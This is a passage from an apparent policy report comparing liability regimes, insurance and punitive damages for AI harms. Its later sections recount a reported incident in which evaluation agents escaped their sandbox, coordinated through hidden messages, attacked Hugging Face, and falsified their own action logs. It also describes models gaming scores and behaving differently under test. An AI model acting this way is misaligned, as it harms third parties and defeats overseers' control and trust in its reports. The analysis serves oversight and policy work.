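Suppose the agent that injured the baker has a hidden fault that will cause $30 million of harm on average. The developer can find the fault with a $1 million study and repair it for $15 million, which would clearly be worthwhile. But whether the developer does so depends on what victims could prove without the study.

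| Liability rule | Cost if the developer doesn't investigate | Cost if it investigates and repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if a third of the losses lead to successful claims | $10 million | $16 million |
| Strict liability, if all victims can prove what caused their injuries | $30 million | $16 million |
| Strict liability, if victims can prove the cause for only a third of the losses | $10 million | $16 million |
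| Negligence with double damages for failing to investigate | $20 million | $16 million |

If the cause of each accident is obvious, strict liability encourages the developer to investigate. But if victims can't trace their injuries to the agent, the developer can still save money by staying ignorant. A study that revealed the cause would also hurt the developer more than under negligence, since claimants wouldn't have to prove that it was careless. Evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

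Strict liability could even encourage a developer to release a model in a way that makes accidents hard to trace. Ramakrishnan compares hosting a model, which lets the developer keep records of use, with publishing the weights. If a hosted model has a 1% chance of enabling a $1 billion cyberattack, and victims could trace the attack to the model 90% of the time, the developer's expected liability is $9 million. If publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack to 2% but lowers the chance of tracing it from 90% to 20%, the expected liability falls to $4 million.

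The developer would therefore save $5 million by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it might owe nothing for a carefully run hosted service but $4 million if a court considered it careless to publish the weights. Courts could reduce this incentive under strict liability by dividing the damages among all the developers whose models might have been responsible. They did something similar for victims of DES, a drug given to pregnant women, by letting them collect damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

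Negligence also favors openness, because claimants must look for evidence of fault. They ask for emails, test results and records of who approved a release, and journalists and regulators may learn from what the claimants find. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls, and that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it pays.

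This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because many cases settle before trial and courts often let companies keep documents confidential. Claimants suing under strict liability also still have a reason to look for misconduct if they want punitive damages. The Raines' original complaint, for example, made strict product liability one of its main claims but still alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. The Raines filed it before they could use the lawsuit to demand OpenAI's documents, so the allegations are better evidence of what claimants want to prove than of what courts can uncover.

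Ramakrishnan also doubts that the law should make injured people do this work for everyone else's benefit. If the baker can prove that the agent malfunctioned, it seems unfair to make her spend years searching for a memo so that the public can read it.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping. They argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability, and cite research in the nuclear industry that reached a similar conclusion based on consultations with judges, lawyers and insurers. This is plausible under negligence if the records show that the company found hazards and fixed them, but much less plausible if they show a hazard it left alone. The argument mostly fails under strict liability, where diligence doesn't reduce compensation. Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear industry avoided "uncomfortable knowledge"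 before the Fukushima disaster while complying with formal procedures, so requiring more paperwork may not be enough.

A written safety goal can create liability under some forms of strict products liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, criticises an approach that counts any departure from the maker's evident intentions as a malfunction. Under that approach, a developer that programmed its agent never to switch off a safety alarm would be liable every time the agent broke that rule, however good the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A developer that wrote no such rule might avoid liability on this ground, so the approach would reward it for doing less. The law could avoid this by judging the agent against what the public reasonably expects of it, regardless of what its developer wrote down.

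Ramakrishnan's proposed penalties more directly target a developer's decision not to investigate. In the table's last row, double damages make it cheaper for the developer to investigate and repair the fault than to ignore it. A legislature could add similar penalties to strict liability. But if victims could prove the cause for only a tenth of the losses, the expected cost of ignoring the fault would be only $6 million even with double damages, and the developer would again prefer not to investigate. A duty to investigate and report would work better in such cases, if officials could punish a breach without waiting for a victim to sue.

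The FDA's experience shows why companies might resist a duty to report problems publicly. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let the makers of about 100 types of medical device report some problems to an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while reports in the hidden database did not. But many doctors and engineers concerned with device safety didn't know the database existed, so they couldn't learn from its 5.8 million reports.

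A law on AI incidents could require public reports but stop claimants from using them as evidence in court. American law generally treats mandatory reports about medical devices this way. A report might still alert the baker's lawyers to a problem, but they would have to prove it with other evidence. Victims would lose some of the help a report could offer, but developers would report more honestly.

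Legislators should also protect developers that make prompt repairs. Galasso and Luo suspect that device companies delay new designs during a lawsuit partly because a claimant may present the change as proof that the old design was defective. States differ on whether courts can admit such evidence. A developer that hosts its own agent could perhaps block the agent's access to safety alarms within days of an accident, and it shouldn't have to worry that doing so would help the baker win her case.

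## Who pays when the harm exceeds the developer's assets

If a court orders a developer with only $5 billion to pay $200 billion, the victims will receive at most $5 billion. Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that the damages exceed its assets and insurance. Its victims lose out under both strict liability and negligence. Both rules also deter less, because the owners of a $5 billion company lose no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $5 billion one. Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread an even more destructive virus.

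*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause.

### A choice between two disasters

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem favours negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but earns considerably more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the developer has $800 billion and would earn an extra $1 billion from the riskier release.

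| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer's average loss under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Under negligence, if a jury would excuse only the safer release | Nothing | $8 billion |
| Under negligence, with a 30% chance that a jury excuses the safer release and a 10% chance that it excuses the riskier one | $5.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
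| Under negligence, if a jury would excuse neither | $8 billion | $8 billion |

Under strict liability, either disaster takes everything the developer has. It has no reason to prefer the smaller one, so it chooses the riskier release, which earns it the extra $1 billion and costs other people an average of $40 billion. Under negligence, the safer release might save the company. Even the modest difference in the table's fourth row is worth $1.6 billion to the developer, more than the extra profit.

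The example assumes that a jury might find a company not negligent even after it caused a trillion-dollar disaster. If jurors would blame the developer whatever it did, negligence has no advantage over strict liability here. Ramakrishnan gives a reason to expect this when he argues, against Weil, that juries can find the release of a dangerous model careless in itself. But his argument about insolvency works only if juries distinguish between a bad release and a worse one.

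Both releases in the example also carry the same 1% risk. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to reduce that risk, because halving it would save the developer $4 billion on average. But that reason is too weak, because halving the risk of the larger disaster would spare other people an average of $25 billion.

In Ramakrishnan's second example, the developer can change the probability of a disaster by choosing among three safety programmes. The developer has $5 billion in assets, and the disaster would cost $200 billion.

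| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus average harm | Cost plus developer's average loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the other two, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. His numbers support this for the advanced programme. If courts treat that programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose.

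But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer does better not to comply, because avoiding liability would cost it $200 million, while the basic programme still costs it only $60 million on average. A negligence rule can therefore improve on strict liability when a company is judgment-proof, but it can't make the company spend more than it stands to lose.

### Companies close to bankruptcy

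A developer that is running out of money has even less reason to be careful. Suppose a start-up will close within a year unless its next model succeeds. If it delays the release for more tests and a competitor releases first, the owners lose their whole investment. If it releases early and the model causes a disaster, they lose the same amount, but if nothing goes wrong, they may become very rich. Releasing early is the better gamble for them, even if the average harm to strangers is much larger than the possible profit.

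A profitable company, by contrast, may take great care to avoid a ruinous lawsuit, because bankruptcy would cost its owners all their future profits as well as the company's present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which companies more at risk from liability than from poor sales may spend more on safety than is efficient, while those more at risk from poor sales spend too little. He also cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low profit margins.

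Frontier developers don't clearly belong to either group. By one estimate OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, but investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, so its owners had a great deal to lose from a disaster. A developer would be much more tempted to gamble if investors stopped covering its losses.

### Compulsory insurance

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. The harm averages $200 million a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own loss averages $10 million. Spending $50 million to halve the risk would save it only $5 million. Insurance can replace a loss that the developer might never pay with a premium that it pays every year.

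If the law makes the developer buy $20 billion of cover, a fair premium is about $200 million, and halving the risk should reduce it by $100 million. That saving makes the safety spending worthwhile, provided the insurer notices the improvement. If the premium stays the same, insurance could make the developer less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay anyway.

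Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, gives two conditions for insurance to reduce accidents despite moral hazard. The first is that something is making companies take too little care, such as limited assets, a race against competitors or overconfident founders. The second is that insurers can correct it. Their ability to do so depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

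He expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt strangers, such as a model that copies itself onto other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He expects it to help least with small, frequent accidents and with accidents that hurt customers, who can often avoid a dangerous product.

He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but not mainly by solving the judgment-proof problem. He asks which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

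This result surprised Trout, who had treated limited assets as the main problem in his earlier work. He now gives more weight to the race for market share and to the cost of doing safety research that competitors can also use. However, insurers will cover only up to $20 billion, and a disaster could cost far more. A loss of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of any of the four large companies.

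Developers have some insurance, including policies for professional errors, injury and property damage, and cyberattacks. A cyber policy, however, would rarely cover a lawsuit over the developer's own AI agent. In late 2025 brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the losses AI had caused so far, even though few policies mentioned AI. Some insurers were adding explicit AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. It is unclear how many policies in force in 2026 contain such exclusions.

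Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. An ordinary policy might pay the baker's $400,000, unless it excludes AI, but it probably wouldn't cover the losses from an AI agent that cut off a region's electricity.

Trout doesn't expect the market to fill this gap, so he wants a law that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes. He wants the law to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), and to forbid developers from relying on "pure captives" (insurers owned by the company they cover). His employer might benefit from such a law, although it didn't fund the research.

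A single insurer could insist on thorough inspections without losing customers to a more lenient competitor, which partly addresses the problem Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. It would still have very little data on AI disasters. Trout expects it, like nuclear insurers, to study how a disaster might happen instead of relying on past claims. That seems possible for some accidents, but engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

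In his AXRP interview, Weil suggests tying licensing to insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to carry that much coverage. The developer could then release the model if it found an insurer it could afford. Weil likes bringing a cautious insurer into the decision, particularly when a company's leaders don't believe in the danger.

In 2024, the largest insurance policies reportedly paid out up to about $10 billion, enough for 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use. A model that might kill 100,000 people would need about $1 trillion of cover. Nobody sells that much, so requiring developers to insure against the full harm would amount to a ban unless the regulator accepted less.

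### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the possible damage from a reactor accident exceeded what private companies and their insurers could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Act's main feature as channelling, which means all claims go to the reactor's operator, who pays without proof of fault. A victim therefore doesn't have to find out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame.

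According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, as of July 2025 the owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether. With a possible 5% surcharge, the insurance and shared payments together provide more than $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the shared payments "retrospective premiums", because the industry pays them only after an accident.

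In a $10 billion accident, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion would come to $100 million per reactor. A $40 billion accident would leave about $24 billion unpaid, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that the scheme can help victims quickly. Money was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, below the $140 million of private cover then available, so the accident didn't test the shared layer.

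Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for a similar arrangement for AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer's liability for them would be strict, limited and exclusive:

- Liability would be strict because Trout thinks the developer can usually reduce the risk most cheaply.
- Limited liability means a cap on damages. Without one, he expects premiums to be prohibitive. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above its assets, together with compulsory insurance, would still make it responsible for more than it is now.
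- Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer. Insurers then don't have to set aside money for the same accident under several companies' policies, which lets them offer more cover at a lower price.

He also thinks the nuclear industry's insurers and its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, have made plants safer. Insurers send specialist engineers to inspect them. The Institute once took ignored warnings about a utility to the company's board and to the government regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. But reactors also need government licences, so this record doesn't show what insurance would achieve alone.

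Exclusivity shields careless deployers from liability. Under Trout's scheme, the warehouse would owe nothing even if its stray password had led to a catastrophe, whereas the ARCH Act still lets victims sue a careless deployer for negligence. The cap is also hard to set. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers build less without making them more careful, but this is a guess. That figure is already ten times the amount he now thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company.

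The industry could supply some of the difference. The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay, which would give each company a reason to watch the others. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each one's share would be larger. If five developers had to provide a $15 billion layer, each would owe up to $3 billion. Collecting the money in advance would be safer, because a serious AI disaster might frighten investors away from the whole industry just when its members had to pay.

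*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that lawyers would also argue about which events the scheme covers. A nuclear accident usually happens at a known plant, but a cyberattack may involve stolen passwords, several human criminals and one AI model, so the victims would have to show that it counts as an AI accident.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some possible disasters are too large for any of these funds to cover. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would make developers pay for that risk through punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that such a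 system could have done something far worse.

The amount follows from a simple idea, which is that the developer should expect to pay for all the harm it can expect to cause. Let *N* be the expected uncompensable harm, meaning the probability of each disaster too large to pay for, multiplied by its size and added together. Let *p* be the probability that the model causes a smaller accident that someone can sue over, and *D* the punitive damages in that case. The developer pays *D* only if the smaller accident happens, so its expected payment is *p × D*. Setting this equal to *N* gives

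*D = N / p*

Suppose the baker's agent, when released, had a 1-in-10,000 chance of switching off safety equipment at many sites at once and causing $5 trillion of damage. *N* is then $500 million. If there was a 25% chance of a smaller accident like the ammonia leak, the developer would owe $2 billion in punitive damages on top of the baker's $400,000. Weil would put part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

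Before the release, the developer would expect to pay an average of $500 million in punitive damages. A safeguard that halved the risk of the larger disaster would reduce that average by $250 million. A safeguard that only halved the chance of a small leak would lower *p* to 12.5% but raise the award to $4 billion, so the average would stay at $500 million. The developer therefore saves on punitive damages by reducing the catastrophic risk, and on ordinary damages by preventing small leaks.

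Several different accidents might be related to the same catastrophe, and some will be more closely related than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a more general formula for one claimant's share:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*CP* is the claimant's ordinary damages, and *CT* is the total harm from the model for which victims could expect to collect damages. *EP* measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure over all injuries victims could sue for. If only one accident is possible, *EP* equals *EA* and *CT* equals *p × CP*, so the formula becomes *N / p* again.

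Weil suggests that a jury could estimate *CT* from the harm the system has actually done. In the baker's case that would be a mistake, because *CT* would be $400,000 instead of $100,000, the award would fall to $500 million, and the developer's expected liability before release would be only $125 million. The jury has to use the harm expected in advance, which is much harder to estimate.

The proposal also depends on near misses being possible. Weil points out that they don't have to happen, because the prospect of paying for one is enough to influence a company. He thinks they are fairly likely from systems that don't try to avoid being caught, or that try to seize control and fail. But he concedes that some kinds of catastrophe may have no smaller version. For example, a model that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop would cause no earlier harm for anyone to sue over.

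Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a disaster. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and hopes to reduce it by giving heavy weight to the *E* terms. But a developer that eliminated the smaller accidents entirely would pay no punitive damages, no matter how large the remaining risk.

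Another difficulty is that experts disagree about the size of the risk. If one expert told the jury that the chance of a $5 trillion disaster was 1 in 1,000 and another said 1 in a million, the award in the baker's case could be $20 billion or $20 million, depending on which estimate the jury accepted. The jury would have to decide what a reasonable person would have believed at the time of release. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of whether the model could cause particular disasters and whether it would try to.

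He isn't much worried about inaccurate juries, provided their errors balance out. But they won't balance out if the largest awards exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer has $3 billion and a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is $4 billion, but the developer pays an average of only $2 billion.

Weil's better answer, in an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of the risk's size. This is true, but most policies don't need such a precise estimate. A regulator can order a developer to block an agent's access to safety alarms without deciding whether the danger is worth $20 million or $20 billion.

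For the worst risks, the punitive damages would bankrupt most developers. Weil's example is a system with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, at $10 million each, the expected harm, *N*, is $80 billion. If a smaller case had a 25% chance of occurring, the award would be $80 billion divided by 0.25, or $320 billion. A developer with $50 billion would then have little more reason to prevent the catastrophe than to prevent an ordinary bankruptcy.

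Weil's proposal also conflicts with current law. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed ordinary damages. The baker's award would be 5,000 times her compensation. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change the malice or recklessness requirement themselves. A state legislature could change it, and he hopes a clear statute would also weaken the constitutional objection by warning companies in advance.

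### Human extinction

Liability cannot compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. It can reduce the risk of extinction only by making developers worry about smaller losses that come first. Compulsory insurance might also help indirectly, since Trout expects that preventing large accidents will reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two are correlated.

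Governments often pay when a disaster is too large for private insurers, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that they could not be made to pay for extinction either. He proposes collecting the money beforehand by having the government charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. It could spend the money on safety research.

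A fee that taxes dangerous training wouldn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. But experts would have to base it on guesses about an event that has never happened, and if they set it too low, nobody could correct the mistake after an extinction.

Weil doubts that anyone can yet measure a model's danger before release well enough to tax it. In the AXRP interview, he also admits that his own proposal would not stop a developer from releasing a system that looked safe on all the available evidence but was not. He thinks only an outright ban on building such systems would prevent this.

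## What a check before deployment can and cannot establish

A developer that believes its model is safe will release it under any liability rule, so if it is wrong, someone else has to find the mistake before release. The certification bills and Aguirre's safe harbours rely on a verifier to do this, and lower the developer's liability when the verifier is satisfied. Whether that is wise depends on what the verifier has established. It might certify that the developer has a safety protocol, that the developer followed it, or that the protocol makes the system safe. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims and weakest for the last.

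The developer of the baker's agent might have a written rule that its agents mustn't use stray passwords. A verifier might need an afternoon to confirm that the rule exists and a few weeks to confirm that the developer ran the trials it requires. The baker still wouldn't know from either finding whether the agent would switch off the ammonia alarm.

### Whether the developer has a protocol

Most frontier developers publish their protocols, but the contents are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so a lack of good examples doesn't fully explain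 the low scores.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger they hadn't already listed. That is a serious gap for anyone in the baker's position, because the usual lists concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks.

The study measures promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Its scores also involve judgement, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry. But a certificate that only confirms that a document like these exists provides very little evidence of safety.

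### Whether the developer followed it

A verifier can't tell whether a company has kept a promise if the promise is too vague. Many of the protocols say that the developer "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly what would count as a violation. The fine also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

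Even when a promise is specific, the verifier gets most of its evidence from the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results weren't misleading. This is sensible, but it works only if the answers are true and the staff who gave them knew what was happening elsewhere in the company. A verifier can probably establish reasonably well that a developer followed a clear protocol by sampling records and interviewing staff, but it can't do so from a questionnaire.

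### Whether the protocol makes the system safe

A developer can also follow a protocol that looks good and still release a dangerous system. Singhal (2026) explains why in *The Conscience Fallacy* by contrasting security with safety. A system is secure if it stays within limits its owner sets, and safe if society is willing to tolerate the remaining risk. Safety therefore depends on the people, tools and buildings around the model as well as on the model itself. Developers write the thresholds in their own protocols, so a model that stays within them has passed the developer's test of security. Singhal accepts that such limits can still reduce the risk.

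Even when the model behaves naturally in tests, the number of trials limits what they can establish. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of nights, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 – *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So if all 2,000 of the developer's trials had been clean, a verifier could be 95% confident only that the agent fails on fewer than about 1 night in 670. With 10,000 warehouses using the agent, there could still be about 15 failures every night. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million nights, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

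The calculation assumes that the trials resemble ordinary nights in a warehouse, which is becoming harder to believe. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that reliable safety testing before deployment had become more difficult. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. There is no known figure for how much the tests miss, and one would be hard to produce.

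This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. During training, developers reward it for doing well on huge numbers of artificial tasks, many of which look like tests. It can learn that certain clues, such as a suspiciously tidy set of files, go with careful grading, and behave more carefully when they are present. It can also learn to pursue the score itself, and cheat in ways that ordinary tasks would not prompt.

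The result of a check also depends on the instructions and software the model is tested with. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. A verifier that tested only the customer version would have seen a much safer model than the one OpenAI's researchers were using.

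A later change to the model can also invalidate a result. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that hosts its own model can at least tell the verifier about a change and undo it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and a finding that the safeguards work doesn't apply to copies whose owners have removed those safeguards. The verifier would have to certify that even the most dangerous version somebody could cheaply make is safe, including versions made with methods nobody has published yet.

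### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had given its agents 898 tasks, each requiring them to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It had switched off the usual safeguards to find out how capable the models were. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake.

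OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents already had a way to produce the answers, but thought the automatic scorer would disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. METR believes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

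Some agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to join. Others noticed that it was outside their task but carried on. One did so after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems followed between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

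The company also monitors its models' written reasoning, but hadn't applied those monitors to this test. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has studied the attack closely since then. The alarm of 27 June also suggests that a monitor is useful only if the person who receives the alert is willing to stop the test.

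METR found that the agents worked on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. An auditor who relied on those logs to confirm that a developer had followed its protocol could be misled even if no one at the company lied.

METR's evidence has limits too. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

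### Checks on development and internal use

The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that required a check only before release would never have applied to it.

The attack also happened during a test with the safeguards off, which is the kind of test a verifier would want to see. A law that demands more testing of dangerous abilities could therefore cause accidents unless somebody first checks the test environment. SB 53 doesn't address this risk. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it requires developers to report to the state only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

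Six months before the break-in, a paper by Brundage and colleagues, including three METR staff, had called for audits of internal use, security and decision-making. The July attack supports them on each point. The model was for internal use, the agents escaped through flaws in a service they shared, and the leaders who handled that service's failure on 5 July didn't understand what another team had seen in May. An outsider who could read the agents' messages and talk to both teams might have made the connection.

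OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, too many for any inspector to watch. Inspectors could more practically verify that automatic monitors are running and that someone has to act on their alerts. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could test whether staff follow this rule by setting off an alarm without notice.

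### California's suit and what each rule would do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law. He also asked the court to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*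 (2026).

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements, but the order is the part of the case most likely to affect safety.

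OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It may help OpenAI to argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, although a similar argument failed in the tugboat case of 1932. But this defence could backfire, because if even careful companies can't control their agents, the activity looks more like blasting and the case for strict liability gets stronger.

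The state isn't suing to compensate Hugging Face. If Hugging Face brought its own claim, the result would depend heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have to compensate Hugging Face? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possibly | The evidence of carelessness is strong, but the duty of care may not cover losses without physical damage |
| Products liability | Probably not | OpenAI had not sold or distributed the model that did most of the damage |
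| Existing strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Uncertain | A court would have to add AI testing to the list and accept intrusion into data as the right kind of harm |
| ARCH Act | Probably not | The harm was far below the thresholds |
| Aguirre's proposed statute | Probably | It has no threshold, and this model had no approved safety case |
| Ohio's certification bill | As under negligence | Nobody had certified the model, so the developer would have no special protection |

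Under a negligence standard, Hugging Face would point to the warnings in May and June, the missing monitors and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI would answer that its agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. That is a fair point about any single flaw, but it is less convincing from a company that was testing its models' ability to find such flaws. Strict liability would make this argument unnecessary. Hugging Face would also have little trouble proving who caused the harm, since OpenAI has admitted causing it.

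The ARCH Act, the most prominent model bill for strict liability, would probably not have applied to this incident. Nobody is known to have died or suffered physical injury, and there is no report of property damage close to $1 billion. The agents reached five customer datasets and copied four private collections of code. The only remaining ground for liability in Tsalidis's draft is disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if a court accepted that a site for sharing AI models was critical infrastructure, the disruption was hardly significant, since Hugging Face says the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A rule that applies only after a catastrophe makes no use of a warning like this one, though supporters could reply that they wrote the Act for something much worse. Weil's proposal for punitive damages in near misses suits the case better, provided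 Hugging Face had a valid claim for its ordinary losses to which a court could add them.

### What an imperfect check is worth

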